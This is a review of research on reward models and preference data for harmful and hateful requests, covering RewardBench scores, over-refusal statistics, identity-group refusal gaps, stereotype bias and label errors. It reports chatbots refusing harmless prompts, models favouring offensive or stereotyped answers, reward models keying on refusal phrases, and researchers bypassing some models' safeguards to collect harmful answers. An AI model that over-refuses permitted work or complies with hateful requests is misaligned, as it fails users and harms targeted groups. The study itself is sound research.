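| Share preferring the compliant answer | Best-fitting margin | Refusals after training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 98.8% |
| 30% | 0.85 | 84.5% |
| 50% | 0 | 50.0% |
| 70% | −0.85 | 15.5% |

A reward model can therefore fit its data perfectly and still barely penalise a hateful answer. If 30 per cent of annotators see nothing wrong with a certain kind of slur, or misread it, the trained chatbot complies about one time in six. Because the labels don't record how strongly annotators preferred one answer to the other, an answer that one group finds deeply degrading gets the same margin as a mildly rude one if the votes split the same way.

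The 63 per cent figure does not give q directly. If the researchers and the workers each departed from a shared correct answer equally often and independently, each did so 24.5 per cent of the time, and the margin would be 1.13. But the figure is an average, which can combine near-unanimous pairs with others that are close to a coin toss. Each pair also had only one label, from the person holding the conversation, so the reward model can estimate q only by averaging over similar requests. This is hard when a kind of hateful request is rare.

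The formula also explains label smoothing, one of the repairs Wang and colleagues tried, which treats each label as having a fixed chance α of being wrong. The smoothed loss is the one above with α in place of q, so training with an α of 0.1 pushes the margin towards 2.20 and keeps it from growing larger. They applied it to the suspicious pairs with negative average margins. Applied to every pair, it would also limit how far a refusal could outscore a hateful answer. With GPT-4 as the judge, chatbots trained against the repaired reward models improved much more on harmful prompts than on ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that labels on harmful prompts may be especially noisy.

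### What chatbots learn from the data

The helpful and harmless halves of the data also conflict. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on helpful comparisons did much worse than chance on harmless ones, and that one trained only on harmless comparisons did much worse than chance on helpful ones. A model trained on both has to distinguish the two kinds of request and apply nearly opposite standards to them. Larger models did this better. A request for a slur generator is a hard case because it is both hateful and a programming task, and a reward model that treated it as ordinary programming would favour the more complete program.

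To test what chatbots learn from this data, Chehbouni and colleagues used DPO to train three older language models, GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B, which had little previous safety training that could confuse the results. After training on the helpful half alone, the models refused at most 1.4 per cent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, a public test for over-refusal. After training on the full data, they refused between 44 and 63 per cent of the unsafe prompts, but they also refused between 16 and 34 per cent of the safe ones, up from almost none.

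Over-refusal varied with the identity group mentioned. The researchers took 50 XSTest prompts about discrimination and put 50 identity terms into each. GPT-2 trained on the full data refused 92 per cent of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88 per cent of those that mentioned Hispanic people, compared with 30 per cent for "young" and 20 per cent for "older". The pattern broadly follows the data, where words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless half, and "young" and "old" in the helpful half. The chatbots seem to have partly learned to treat the mention of a group as a sign of harm. This fails the people safety training is meant to protect, and it does little to stop hateful requests that name no group.

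Removing every pair whose prompt contained one of the 50 terms reduced refusals of safe prompts for almost all the groups. On XSTest as a whole, GPT-2's refusals fell from 33.7 to 23.2 per cent for safe prompts, but also from 61.2 to 49.2 per cent for unsafe ones, so some of the gain may come from generally weaker safety training. The refusal counts are also rough because they relied on phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also appear when a chatbot apologises for not understanding, as it often does in the chosen answers. These experiments did not use a reward model, though DPO learns from the same pairs.

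A model can learn to refuse more often without becoming less prejudiced. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on preferences with three methods, mostly using the Helpful and Harmless data. They then showed the models social media posts in African American English and in Standard American English, including pairs with the same meaning, and asked what the writer was like. For each personality trait, they compared the probability a model gave it after posts in one dialect with the probability after posts in the other. The logarithm of the ratio between the two is zero if dialect makes no difference. Because the prompts never mention race, this measures covert bias.

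Before training, Llama 3 linked both very favourable and very unfavourable traits to African American English, and neutral ones to Standard American English. That pattern remained after all three methods. On posts with matched meanings, DPO moved the trait scores by 0.175 on average, which changes the ratio of probabilities by about 19 per cent. When the model had first been trained to follow instructions, the shift was only 0.053, or about 5 per cent. Overt bias, which the researchers measured by naming racial groups, changed more. Training for longer, using other preference datasets or translating the data into African American English did not remove the covert pattern.

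Barnhart and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, so full training might have a larger effect. The method that needed a reward model used a ready-made one, and a biased association is not the same as agreeing to write slurs. Their results are therefore little guide to how a reward model would score a hateful answer. The results do suggest that preference training can make a chatbot's answers more acceptable without changing the associations behind them. Bai and colleagues found a hint of this in 2022, when training made their chatbots' text about every racial and religious group more positive, but it was unclear whether the differences between groups had narrowed.

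### The case for the dataset

Despite these faults, training on the data does make chatbots less harmful. *Constitutional AI* (2022) reports that Anthropic's chatbots trained on both halves were significantly more harmless than those trained on the helpful half alone. The reward models also gave lower scores to answers that other researchers had marked as harmful in a separate set of hostile conversations, so some of what they learned carried over to new material.

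Comparisons are also practical because two workers may agree that one insult is worse than another even if they disagree about what is acceptable, and neither has to write down a standard.

The dataset was also an early public resource when developers kept most such data private, and its publication allowed outsiders to find its faults. By the 2024 audit, more than 1,000 papers had cited it, developers had used it to train more than 200 models, and other researchers had reused its red-team questions for safety tuning.

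Later users of the data share some of the blame. Bai and colleagues warned in the original paper that their method of collecting harmlessness data was probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour, and advised others to have workers choose the better answer instead. Chehbouni and colleagues found that fewer than half of 100 prominent papers citing the work were about safety, and that many treated the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness as an unavoidable consequence of safety rather than a possible result of poor data. Even if workers chose the better answer, both answers in some pairs would be hateful, which is why annotators for some later datasets also judge whether each answer is harmful in its own right.

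## Reward models that preferred offensive answers on RewardBench

A simple way to check whether a reward model penalises hateful answers is to see whether it scores a refusal above an offensive answer to the same request. In 2024 Lambert and colleagues published RewardBench, the first public toolkit for testing reward models, which includes 100 such pairs. They ran more than 80 models through the full test. One of them, UltraRM-13B, scored the refusal higher in only 21 of the 100 pairs.

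The offensive pairs belong to a safety section of 740 pairs. The refusal should score higher in 490 of these, including 100 pairs on dangerous requests. The other 250 come from XSTest and check for over-refusal. Their requests are harmless but contain alarming words, so the helpful answer should score higher. Random scores would get half of all pairs right.

Lambert and colleagues also tested chatbots trained with DPO, scoring each answer by the probability ratio that DPO uses in place of a reward model's score. The Tulu, StableLM, Qwen and Zephyr-7B-Gemma models in the table are DPO chatbots.

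| Model | Offensive requests, refusal scored higher | Dangerous requests, refusal scored higher | Harmless requests with alarming words, helpful answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-8B | 97% | 93% | 87.2% |
| Starling-34B | 97% | 84% | 93.6% |
| Tulu 2 70B | 89% | 82% | 90.4% |
| StableLM 2 12B | 95% | 93% | 56.8% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 83% | 93% | 41.6% |
| Ziya-7B | 69% | 39% | 90.4% |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 61% | 25% | 92.4% |
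| UltraRM-13B | 21% | 18% | 94.8% |

With only 100 pairs, each figure for offensive requests has a standard error of up to 5 points, so the gap between Ziya and Zephyr-7B-Gemma may be chance. UltraRM's result is too far below the 50 per cent expected from random scores to be chance, which means UltraRM could tell the two kinds of answer apart but usually preferred the offensive one.

### Discriminating, refusing everything and complying with everything

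Lambert and colleagues group these models into three patterns, which a small formula can reproduce. Let H be 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and write the refusal's lead over the compliant answer as

lead = a + b × H

Here *a* is the model's general liking for refusals and *b* is the extra credit that a refusal earns when the request is harmful.

A discriminating model might have *a* = −1 and *b* = 2.5, so the refusal trails by 1 on harmless requests and leads by 1.5 on harmful ones. ArmoRM, Starling and Tulu behave roughly like this. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the refusal leads by 1 on harmless requests and by 1.5 on harmful ones, so the model favours refusing everything, as StableLM and Qwen tend to do. With *a* = −2 and *b* = 0.5, the refusal trails by 2 on harmless requests and by 1.5 on harmful ones, so the model favours complying with everything, as UltraRM mostly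 did.

On an offensive request, the discriminating model and the one that refuses everything both score the refusal 1.5 higher than the other answer. The difference between them therefore shows up only on harmless requests, and on the offensive pairs StableLM's 95 per cent looks almost as good as Starling's 97.

The names of the patterns exaggerate a little. Qwen scored the refusal higher on only 58 per cent of the harmless requests, and Ziya and Zephyr-7B-Gemma favoured the refusal on most offensive requests. Those two did far worse on dangerous requests, so offensive content was easier for them, although a 2026 test that separates harms by category found discrimination to be the hardest. The models that could tell harmful requests from harmless ones also made mistakes. On 136 further questions from Do-Not-Answer, a set of questions that a chatbot should refuse, ArmoRM favoured the refusal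 79.4 per cent of the time and Starling 61.8 per cent.

### What the low-scoring models had learned from

Lambert and colleagues describe UltraRM and Zephyr-7B-Gemma as models focused on helpfulness without a strong notion of safety. UltraRM's training data included Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless set, but Lambert and colleagues name the dataset only as a whole, so it is unclear whether UltraRM's developers used both halves. If they used only the helpful half, UltraRM's score of 21 per cent would fit Bai and colleagues' finding that a reward model trained only on that half did much worse than chance on harmless comparisons. If they also used the harmless half, the shortage of clear refusals among that half's chosen answers could have contributed to the low score.

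The Zephyr chatbots provide more direct evidence. According to Lambert and colleagues, Zephyr-7B-alpha and Zephyr-7B-beta differ only in how their developers filtered UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Alpha scored 74.3 per cent on RewardBench's safety section, and beta scored 61.0. Lambert and colleagues link the gap to the removal of refusals from the data, presumably beta's. Beta scored higher on ordinary chat, with 95.3 per cent against alpha's 91.6, so a developer who looked only at the chat score would have considered the filtering a success.

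This comparison covers only one pair of chatbots, and nobody retrained them to see how much the scores vary by chance. UltraFeedback also cannot be the whole explanation, because Tulu 2 7B and Zephyr-7B-Gemma both finished their training on it, yet scored 73.3 and 52.9 per cent on safety. They started from different base models and had different instruction training beforehand, so some of what a model rewards comes from these earlier stages.

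### A harder test and higher scores

The low scores of 2024 are no longer typical of leading reward models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by setting one right answer against three wrong ones. A model passes only if it scores the right answer highest, so random scoring succeeds 25 per cent of the time. Even a good model scores lower in this format. If it rates a refusal above each of three harmful answers, taken separately, in 97 per cent of cases, it may rate the refusal above all three in as few as 91 per cent, because the errors can fall on different requests.

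The safety section has 450 items, with requests based on CoCoNot, a collection for testing when chatbots should decline. Malik and colleagues had trouble finding enough wrong answers because most of the recent chatbots refused correctly. They used a wide range of models, including one with deliberately weak safety training, and bypassed the safeguards of some others to get them to comply. They also left out several kinds of request where people disagree about what a chatbot should do.

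In the table of 21 leading models, safety scores range from 88.1 to 96.9 per cent. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the best model overall, scored 96.7. No model scored above 66.3 on following precise instructions. General-purpose chatbots acting as judges did slightly worse on safety than most dedicated reward models. Claude Opus 4 scored 89.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88.1, though their providers' filters may have blocked some of the requests. None of these figures separates hateful requests from other harms.

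Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models, which allow a better comparison of training data than the two Zephyr chatbots do. They used Tulu, which has about 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, and Skywork, which has about 80,000 pairs from existing datasets, including the safety pairs that Liu and colleagues had filtered twice.

| Starting model | Safety score, Tulu data | Safety score, Skywork data | Safety score, both |
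|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 86.7% | 92.0% | 89.6% |
| Tulu 3 8B, after supervised training | 81.1% | 88.0% | 89.8% |
| Tulu 3 8B, after DPO | 81.3% | 90.4% | 86.0% |
| Tulu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 81.8% | 89.3% | 86.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 78.4% | 83.6% | 79.8% |

The Skywork data gave a safety score 5 to 9 points higher than the Tulu data in every row, with less than a third as many pairs. Adding the Tulu data to the Skywork data lowered the score in four of the five rows. This supports the view that a reward model learns to penalise harmful answers from the right pairs, and that adding many other pairs can weaken this effect.

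But part of the difference may come from other training choices. Each figure comes from the version with the best average across all six sections of the test. The Qwen model trained on Tulu data scored 88.0 per cent on safety after one pass through the data but only 78.4 after two. Malik and colleagues' table reports the second version because its overall average was slightly higher. If they had picked the first, the Tulu data would have beaten the Skywork data in that row.

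A good test score also does not guarantee a good chatbot. When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers to a prompt, their average RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks across seven tasks, none of which measured safety. The link was weaker in reinforcement learning. One reward model with a RewardBench 2 score of 72.9 raised a chatbot's average on general tasks from 54.1 to only 54.5, while another with a score of 55.6 raised it to 60.7. The first was built from a different starting model than the chatbot, and Malik and colleagues found that such a mismatch limited the chatbot's improvement even when the reward model had a high test score.

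### Recognising refusals instead of harm

In RewardBench's offensive pairs, the chosen answer is always a refusal and the rejected answer is always offensive text. A reward model can therefore rank every pair correctly by recognising refusals, without having learned anything about what makes the other answer offensive. The harmless XSTest requests can reveal a model that favours refusals for every request, but not one that favours them based only on whether the request looks harmful.

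RewardBench 2 is more exposed to this problem. Every safety item compares one refusal with three answers that comply, so a reward model that always prefers refusals would score very well. In one published item, the user asks for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and the refusal counts as the right answer. Many people would want a chatbot to help with that, perhaps with a warning about infection.

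Testing whether a reward model penalises harm itself would require different pairs of answers. For the slur-generator request, one could pair a working program with an answer that discusses the damage slurs do but never explicitly refuses. Neither answer would contain the usual refusal phrases, so a model that rewards those phrases would have to score the two on the rest of their content.

### Safety items with doubtful labels

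Some of the labels in these tests are also wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for mislabelled items in seven tests using the answers of 114 models. Item response theory is a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together. Land and Bikel write the probability that a model agrees with an item's label as

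P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones (not the *a* and *b* of the earlier formula), *c* is the agreement expected from very weak models and *d* is the agreement expected from very strong ones. They fit each item twice, once with *d* = 1 and once with *d* = 0. With *d* = 1, agreement rises towards certainty as models get stronger. With *d* = 0 it falls towards zero, which is what one would expect if the label is wrong. They flag an item when the second version fits better.

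This method flagged 15 safety items in RewardBench, or 4 per cent of those that could be analysed, and 24 in RewardBench 2, or 7 per cent. Not every flagged item is an error. Across all seven tests, GPT-5.4 classified 81 per cent of flagged items as mislabelled or debatable. The method assumes that stronger models are more often right. If the strongest chatbots made the same mistakes about which requests to refuse, it would wrongly flag correct labels.

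Land and Bikel checked the most suspicious items by hand. In RewardBench's safety section, all the wrong labels they found favoured refusals of plainly harmless requests, such as a user's request for help drafting a legal notice to a neighbour about a shared fence. In RewardBench 2 the errors went both ways, with some labels favouring an answer that complied with a harmful request, even though Malik and colleagues report checking every safety item by hand. Land, who worked on both papers, now puts the share checked at roughly half.

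A third test, RM-Bench, has an error more relevant to hateful content. The prompt in question is a nonsensical question about why brown rice cannot speak correct English. The answer marked as right gives an invented derogatory slang meaning for the phrase, and the one marked as wrong describes the question as nonsensical or possibly offensive. A reward model that correctly preferred the second answer would lose a point.

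Such errors matter most for the highest-scoring models. If 7 per cent of the labels in RewardBench 2's safety section were wrong, a reward model with perfect judgment would score 93 per cent. Several models score above 96, so they probably agree with many of the doubtful labels. Across all the preference tests in the audit, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B agreed with 78 per cent of the labels flagged as wrong, compared with 38 per cent for similar models. Its training data may have overlapped with the tests, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them. Land and Bikel could not tell which, because the developers have not released the data. Either way, a lead of two or three points on the safety section is weak evidence that one model penalises harm better than another.

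### Changes in wording that leave the meaning alone

In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary variations in wording, not deliberate edits like those to the slur-generator guide. They made five kinds of change to requests, such as typing errors or a stray web link, and five to answers, such as synonyms, added length, new formatting or translation into another language. They then measured how much each change lowered the reward model's confidence, defined as the Bradley–Terry probability that the chosen answer beats the rejected one.

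A reward model's confidence in a refusal can fall a long way before the ranking reverses. If a change in wording cuts the refusal's margin from 1.5 to 1.0, the probability that it is preferred drops from 0.82 to 0.73. The refusal still ranks higher, so a test like RewardBench would record no change. But the simple chatbot from the first section, with β at 0.5, would refuse 88 per cent of the time instead of 95.

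Zang and colleagues divided the average drop by the standard deviation of the drops to get an effect size. To check whether the drop could be due to chance, they repeatedly flipped the signs of the individual drops at random and counted how often the result was at least as large as the real one. They tested 26 reward models on RM-Bench this way and counted 21 with significant weaknesses on general chat, mostly when the wording of the answers changed. The models were steady on mathematics and code, where answers are right or wrong, but brittle on safety, both when they should favour fulfilling a request and when they should favour refusing it.

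Models with the same RewardBench score could differ greatly in this respect. ArmoRM and Starling-34B both got 97 per cent of the offensive pairs right. On general chat, Starling showed no significant drop under any of the ten changes, while ArmoRM had effect sizes of 0.35 for synonyms and 0.50 for translation. Zang and colleagues do not give a similar breakdown for hateful requests, but they found that the weaknesses carry over to training. With each of ten reward models, they trained one chatbot on clean text and another on altered text, and had GPT-5 compare the two. The more sensitive the reward model, the worse the chatbot trained on altered text did, with a rank correlation of −0.88. All the training used general conversation.

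### Partial answers and full compliance

These tests mostly treat answers as either refusal or compliance, but real answers often fall in between. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared five kinds of answer: a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a refusal that offers something related, partial compliance and full compliance. Partial compliance gives general information without usable details and never openly refuses.

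They used five leading reward models to score all five responses to 45 requests that look innocent and 440 from CASE-Bench that look harmful but can be harmless in the right context. Each request appeared three times, once alone, once with a benign motive and once with a malicious one. On the innocent-looking requests, most of the reward models sensibly favoured full or partial compliance when the motive was benign, and flat or explained refusals when it was malicious.

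On CASE-Bench, however, two of the five models ranked full compliance first whatever the user's motive. One was a 13-billion-parameter Tulu model and the other was QRM-Gemma-2-27B, which had scored 95.8 per cent on RewardBench 2's safety section. These results may be compatible, because many of the wrong answers in RewardBench 2 came from models with weak or bypassed safeguards, whereas Zheng and colleagues defined full compliance as a complete answer that still keeps to ethical standards. Their compliant answers were probably milder, and ranking them first is defensible when the motive is benign but much harder to defend when the user has stated a malicious one. QRM-Gemma-2-27B's high score on RewardBench 2 evidently did not ensure that it would take the motive into account.

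Reward models often ranked partial compliance last, even though people liked it better than any form of refusal. In a study where 480 participants played users with benign or malicious motives, partial compliance reduced positive impressions less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Participants liked full compliance best, even when their assigned motive was malicious, so their preferences don't show which responses are safe.

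If the reward models had scored answers on harm alone, partial answers would have ranked between refusals and full compliance, because they reveal more than the former and less than the latter. They ranked last, which suggests that something else lowered their scores. The models may have penalised vagueness, which is plausible because Zheng and colleagues made these answers deliberately vague. They may also have penalised the lack of an explicit refusal. The study did not separate these two explanations.

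When a chatbot is trained on such a ranking, answers between compliance and refusal score lower than either. Suppose a reward model gives a complete slur generator 1.0, a general discussion of slurs 0.2 and a flat refusal 1.5. A chatbot that usually supplies the generator loses score if it shifts towards the discussion, even though the discussion is less harmful. Its score rises only if it already refuses often enough for training to reinforce the refusals. If the reward model ranked full compliance first, training would not move the chatbot away from compliance at all.

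## Discrimination as the weakest safety category in a 2026 test

Most safety tests average many kinds of harm, so a reward model can earn a high safety score while often preferring discriminatory answers. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) scored the harms separately in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*. They tested 27 models (16 dedicated reward models and 11 chatbots trained on preferences) and studied five of the dedicated models in depth.

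The safety test has 1,183 pairs, each with a safe and an unsafe answer to the same request. A reward model is right if it scores the safe answer higher. The pairs fall into five categories: discrimination, information hazards (such as leaks of personal data), malicious use (such as hacking and fraud), societal risks (such as disinformation), and system risks (such as attacks on AI systems).

| Reward model | Discrimination (161 pairs) | System risks (225) | Malicious use (280) | Societal risks (243) | Information hazards (274) |
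|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-8B | 85.7% | 90.2% | 92.5% | 93.4% | 96.4% |
| InternLM2-7B | 84.5% | 83.1% | 88.2% | 89.3% | 92.3% |
| INF-ORM-70B | 81.4% | 82.2% | 88.6% | 91.8% | 94.2% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 76.4% | 84.0% | 81.8% | 88.1% | 90.5% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 76.4% | 77.8% | 88.2% | 81.1% | 92.0% |
| Average | 80.9% | 83.5% | 87.9% | 88.7% | 93.1% |

Discrimination was the weakest category for every model except InternLM2, which did slightly worse on system risks. ArmoRM and Eurus each ranked 123 of the 161 discrimination pairs correctly. In the other 38, about a quarter of the total, the discriminatory answer scored at least as high as the safe one, so a chatbot would get no more reward for choosing the safe answer, and usually less.

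### How much 161 pairs can show

With only 161 pairs, chance matters. The standard error of a share p measured on n pairs is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.764 × 0.236 / 161) = 0.033

so the 95 per cent interval around 76.4 per cent runs from about 70 to 83. ArmoRM's score on information hazards was 14.1 points higher. The standard error of that gap is 3.8 points, so chance is a poor explanation for it. The same holds for Skywork, INF-ORM and Eurus, whose gaps are all more than three and a half times their standard errors.

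The gap between discrimination and the next-weakest category is much less certain. It ranges from 0.8 points for INF-ORM to 5.4 for ArmoRM and does not exceed 1.4 standard errors in any of the four models. The agreement among the models adds limited support because they all scored the same 161 pairs, so a few odd pairs could lower every score. INF-ORM was also trained on data derived from Skywork's. The results show that discrimination is harder for these models than information hazards, but not that it is the hardest category.

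### Whether safety training generalises badly to discrimination

Ghazaryan and Dönmez conclude that safety training generalises less well to discriminatory harm than to harms that developers prohibit more explicitly. They did not test this explanation. Testing it would have required training models on known amounts of data about each harm.

The results in the other categories only partly support it. On average, the five models did almost as badly on system risks, which have little to do with prejudice. Uneven results are also common in other evaluations. *aiXamine* (2026), a broad evaluation of chatbots, found that chatbots that behaved safely in one category often didn't in another, especially in security tests. In its general safety test, Grok 3 scored above 90 in two categories and below 70 in three others.

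The ranking of categories also depends on the test. *RMB* (2024) used mostly real user prompts and found that leading reward models were generally weak on privacy. In the 2026 test, privacy breaches belong to information hazards, the category on which all five models did best. A low score in a category may therefore reflect how its test pairs were written as much as what the models learned.

Liu and colleagues took Skywork's safety pairs from WildGuardMix, which contains many hateful requests. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, adapted 800 of its prompts into templates for attacks on social groups. Skywork therefore probably learned from some pairs of this kind, although Liu and colleagues removed the plain requests. It had the highest discrimination score of the five, but discrimination was still its weakest category. Poor generalisation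 could explain this, but so could a shortage of relevant pairs.

The test pairs themselves may be harder or less reliable in this category. The synthetic-data company Gretel (2024) generated them with language models. In the example that Ghazaryan and Dönmez print, the user asks the chatbot to imagine being a consultant who seeks a secret search-engine algorithm based on "microaggressions", or subtle slights. The safe answer suggests ethical methods instead. The unsafe answer plays along and adds a story about a dead uncle but insults nobody. A reward model that gets this pair wrong might still penalise a slur generator.

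The example may also explain why a general preference for refusals helped little. StableLM and Qwen1.5, which tended to favour refusals on RewardBench, got only 57.7 and 54.3 per cent of the 1,183 pairs right. If many safe answers redirect the user without refusing outright, a model cannot identify them by the usual refusal phrases.

Wrong labels may also explain the low score. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), a study of chatbot answers, found that answers classified as harmful in the hate category tended to be refutations or counter-speech. If Gretel's labels contain the same mistake, a reward model loses points for preferring an answer that argues against hatred.

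A rough calculation shows how common such mistakes would have to be. If a model's true accuracy is t and a share e of the labels is reversed, its measured accuracy is

t(1 − e) + (1 − t)e

If ArmoRM were as accurate on discrimination as on information hazards (90.5 per cent), about 17 per cent of the discrimination labels would have to be reversed to bring its score down to 76.4 per cent. For the other three models whose lowest score was also on discrimination, the figure is between 12 and 19 per cent. Land and Bikel flagged no more than 7 per cent of the safety items in either version of RewardBench, so label errors probably explain only part of the gap, unless Gretel's labels are much worse.

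Even with perfect labels, results for the discrimination category would be weak evidence about slurs. The category covers 12 subcategories, including ageism, gender bias and religious intolerance, with about 13 pairs for each. Harassment falls under a separate category, malicious use, so some hateful requests may not be in the discrimination category.

The five models also date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The wider pool includes two 70-billion-parameter reward models released with RewardBench 2 in 2025. They got 91.7 and 92.0 per cent of all the safety pairs right, about the same as Skywork's 92.2. Ghazaryan and Dönmez do not break those two scores down by category.

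### Stereotypes that cancel out in the average

A reward model may also favour prejudice when nobody has asked for anything harmful. To test for this, Ghazaryan and Dönmez used StereoSet, a dataset of short texts with alternative continuations. One text introduces a Hispanic professor. In the stereotypical continuation he came to the country illegally, and in the anti-stereotypical one he is a legal citizen. A third continuation, about a bruised knee, is irrelevant.

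They summarised each model's choices between the first two continuations as log-odds:

log-odds = ln(share of pairs won by the anti-stereotype / share won by the stereotype)

Zero means that each kind of continuation wins half the time, and a negative value means that the stereotype wins more often. Skywork's overall value of −0.037 looks almost neutral, but the separate results look very different. Their counts are calculated from the published log-odds.

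| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Anti-stereotype scored higher | Share | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 976 | 558 | 57.2% | 0.289 |
| Religion | 78 | 47 | 60.3% | 0.416 |
| Profession | 827 | 349 | 42.2% | −0.315 |
| Gender | 242 | 88 | 36.4% | −0.560 |
| All | 2,123 | 1,042 | 49.1% | −0.037 |

The anti-stereotype won 78 more pairs than an even split would give on race and religion together, and about 98 fewer on profession and gender. The two biases nearly cancel, so a developer who saw only the average would miss both. The religion result is the least certain because it rests on only 78 pairs.

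Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 clearly favoured gender stereotypes and 12 clearly favoured occupational ones, while none clearly favoured anti-stereotypes in either category. On race, seven favoured the stereotype and seven favoured the anti-stereotype.

A reward model that avoids stereotypes can also prefer irrelevant text. InternLM2-7B, which avoided stereotypes most strongly of the five models, scored the irrelevant sentence above the stereotypical one in 56 per cent of pairs, possibly because it penalised the stereotype so heavily. But its apparent fairness depended on the wording of the prompt. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an instruction to continue the text, InternLM2 strongly preferred the relevant sentence and slightly favoured stereotypes overall.

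A reward model's result on one test of gender bias also doesn't predict its result on another. ArmoRM showed almost no preference between male and female versions on WinoGender, which changes only the pronoun in a sentence about someone's job. On StereoSet, it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models.

A reward model can prefer anti-stereotypes and still fail to reject harmful answers. InternLM2-20B avoided racial and religious stereotypes more than almost any other model in the pool, yet got only 71.2 per cent of the safety pairs right. Tulu-3-70B-SFT-RM, a 70-billion-parameter model released with RewardBench 2, got 92.0 per cent right but favoured stereotypes about race and religion.

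### What benchmark rank predicts

Developers often choose a reward model by its RewardBench score. Across the 24 models with published scores, Ghazaryan and Dönmez found a rank correlation of 0.67 between that score and accuracy on the safety pairs. The score's correlation with avoiding stereotypes was positive for race (0.56) and religion (0.52) but negative for gender (−0.37).

That negative correlation does not show that better reward models are more sexist. It could be chance (p = 0.07), and it comes partly from mixing two types of model. The chatbots had gender scores near zero, while the dedicated reward models tended to favour stereotypes whatever their rank. Among the 13 dedicated reward models with published scores, the gender correlation was 0.18, which is too weak to distinguish from zero.

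The correlations for race and religion rose to 0.73 and 0.70 in this smaller group, but they seem to reflect differences between families of models built on the same base. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared each of the 24 models only with others from its family, both correlations fell to about zero. Choosing the higher-ranked of two reward models from one family may therefore do nothing to reduce racial bias.

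### Stronger protection for some groups than others

Chatbots also protect some groups more than others. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 openly available chatbots for over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests. They report that the chatbots strongly protected prominent racial and religious groups, sometimes refusing harmless prompts about them, but protected disabled people less.

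The evidence for over-refusal is fairly strong. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3 per cent of harmless prompts about Jewish people, about twice its average of 8.6 per cent. Two language models used as judges gave closely matching rates for how often the chatbots refused harmless prompts.

The claim about disability rests mainly on one chatbot's results. Airavata-7B, an Indian model, gave unsafe answers to 8.99 per cent of hateful prompts about people with mental disabilities, compared with 3.69 per cent for Jewish people and 3.00 per cent for Black people. The other models in the audit's table show no general gap for disabled people. Their average rate was 0.36 per cent for mental disability and 0.28 per cent for physical disability, compared with 0.39 per cent for Jewish people and 0.47 per cent for women.

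Differences this small also depend on the judge. One judge classified 0.11 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to hateful prompts as unsafe, and the other 1.12 per cent. This tenfold difference is larger than most of the differences between groups.

Khorramrouz and Levy made a cleaner comparison by keeping each hateful request the same and changing only the group it attacked. They tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Among ten religious groups, all three chatbots most often refused requests targeting Jews or Muslims and least often refused those targeting Taoists. This supports the finding about prominent religious groups. Since every request was harmful, the problem is the lower refusal rates for other groups. The study did not include disabled people.

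Some evidence of a disability gap comes from reward models themselves. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven of them on BBQ, a set of questions that invite stereotyped answers but also allow the answer "unknown". The models did worse on questions about disabled people than on questions about some other groups, such as women and Hispanic people. But choosing a fair answer to such a question is a different task from penalising abuse.

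### Why behaviour alone cannot identify the cause

Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that safety datasets contain many labelled examples about race and religion but too few about disability. They acknowledge that they cannot verify this from the chatbots' behaviour. Ghazaryan and Dönmez's explanation for discrimination has the same problem.

Suppose a reward model scores a refusal 1.5 higher than a hateful answer about a religious group, but only 0.5 higher than a similar answer about disabled people. The training data may have contained few pairs about disability. Or it may have contained thousands, with annotators preferring the hateful answer in 38 per cent of them, a split for which 0.5 is the best-fitting margin. The weakness may also come from the language model underlying the reward model. The scores would be the same in each case, but the fixes would differ. More pairs would help in the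 first case, but not in the second if new annotators judged the same way.

A chatbot's behaviour has even more possible causes, because developers also train chatbots on example answers and may add filters that block certain requests. Finding the same pattern in chatbots from several companies doesn't identify the cause either, since companies often reuse the same datasets and base models.

To separate these causes, researchers could train copies of one language model on datasets of equal size and label quality, varying only the share of pairs about disabled people. If the gap narrowed as that share rose, a shortage of such pairs would be at least part of the cause. Chehbouni and colleagues did something similar when they removed pairs that mentioned identity groups, but they were studying over-refusal, and this also reduced the total amount of safety data.

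## Refusal phrases, dialect and quoted stereotypes as surface features

A reward model can learn to reward short answers instead of harmless ones, as the first section showed, and refusal phrases can mislead it in the same way. Suppose it registers only two features of an answer: whether the answer is harmful, and whether it contains a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". The score is

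score = −a × harm + b × phrase

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. If every refusal in the data has the phrase and no compliant answer does, a refusal scores b and a compliant answer scores −a. The margin is a + b on every pair, so the pairs fix only that sum. As *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) notes, limited preference data cannot distinguish the true reward from incorrect alternatives.

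A phrase-based model might have a = 0.5 and b = 2.5, while a harm-based model might have a = 2.5 and b = 0.5. Both models have a margin of 3.0 and a loss of 0.05 on every training pair. They differ on kinds of answer that the data never contained.

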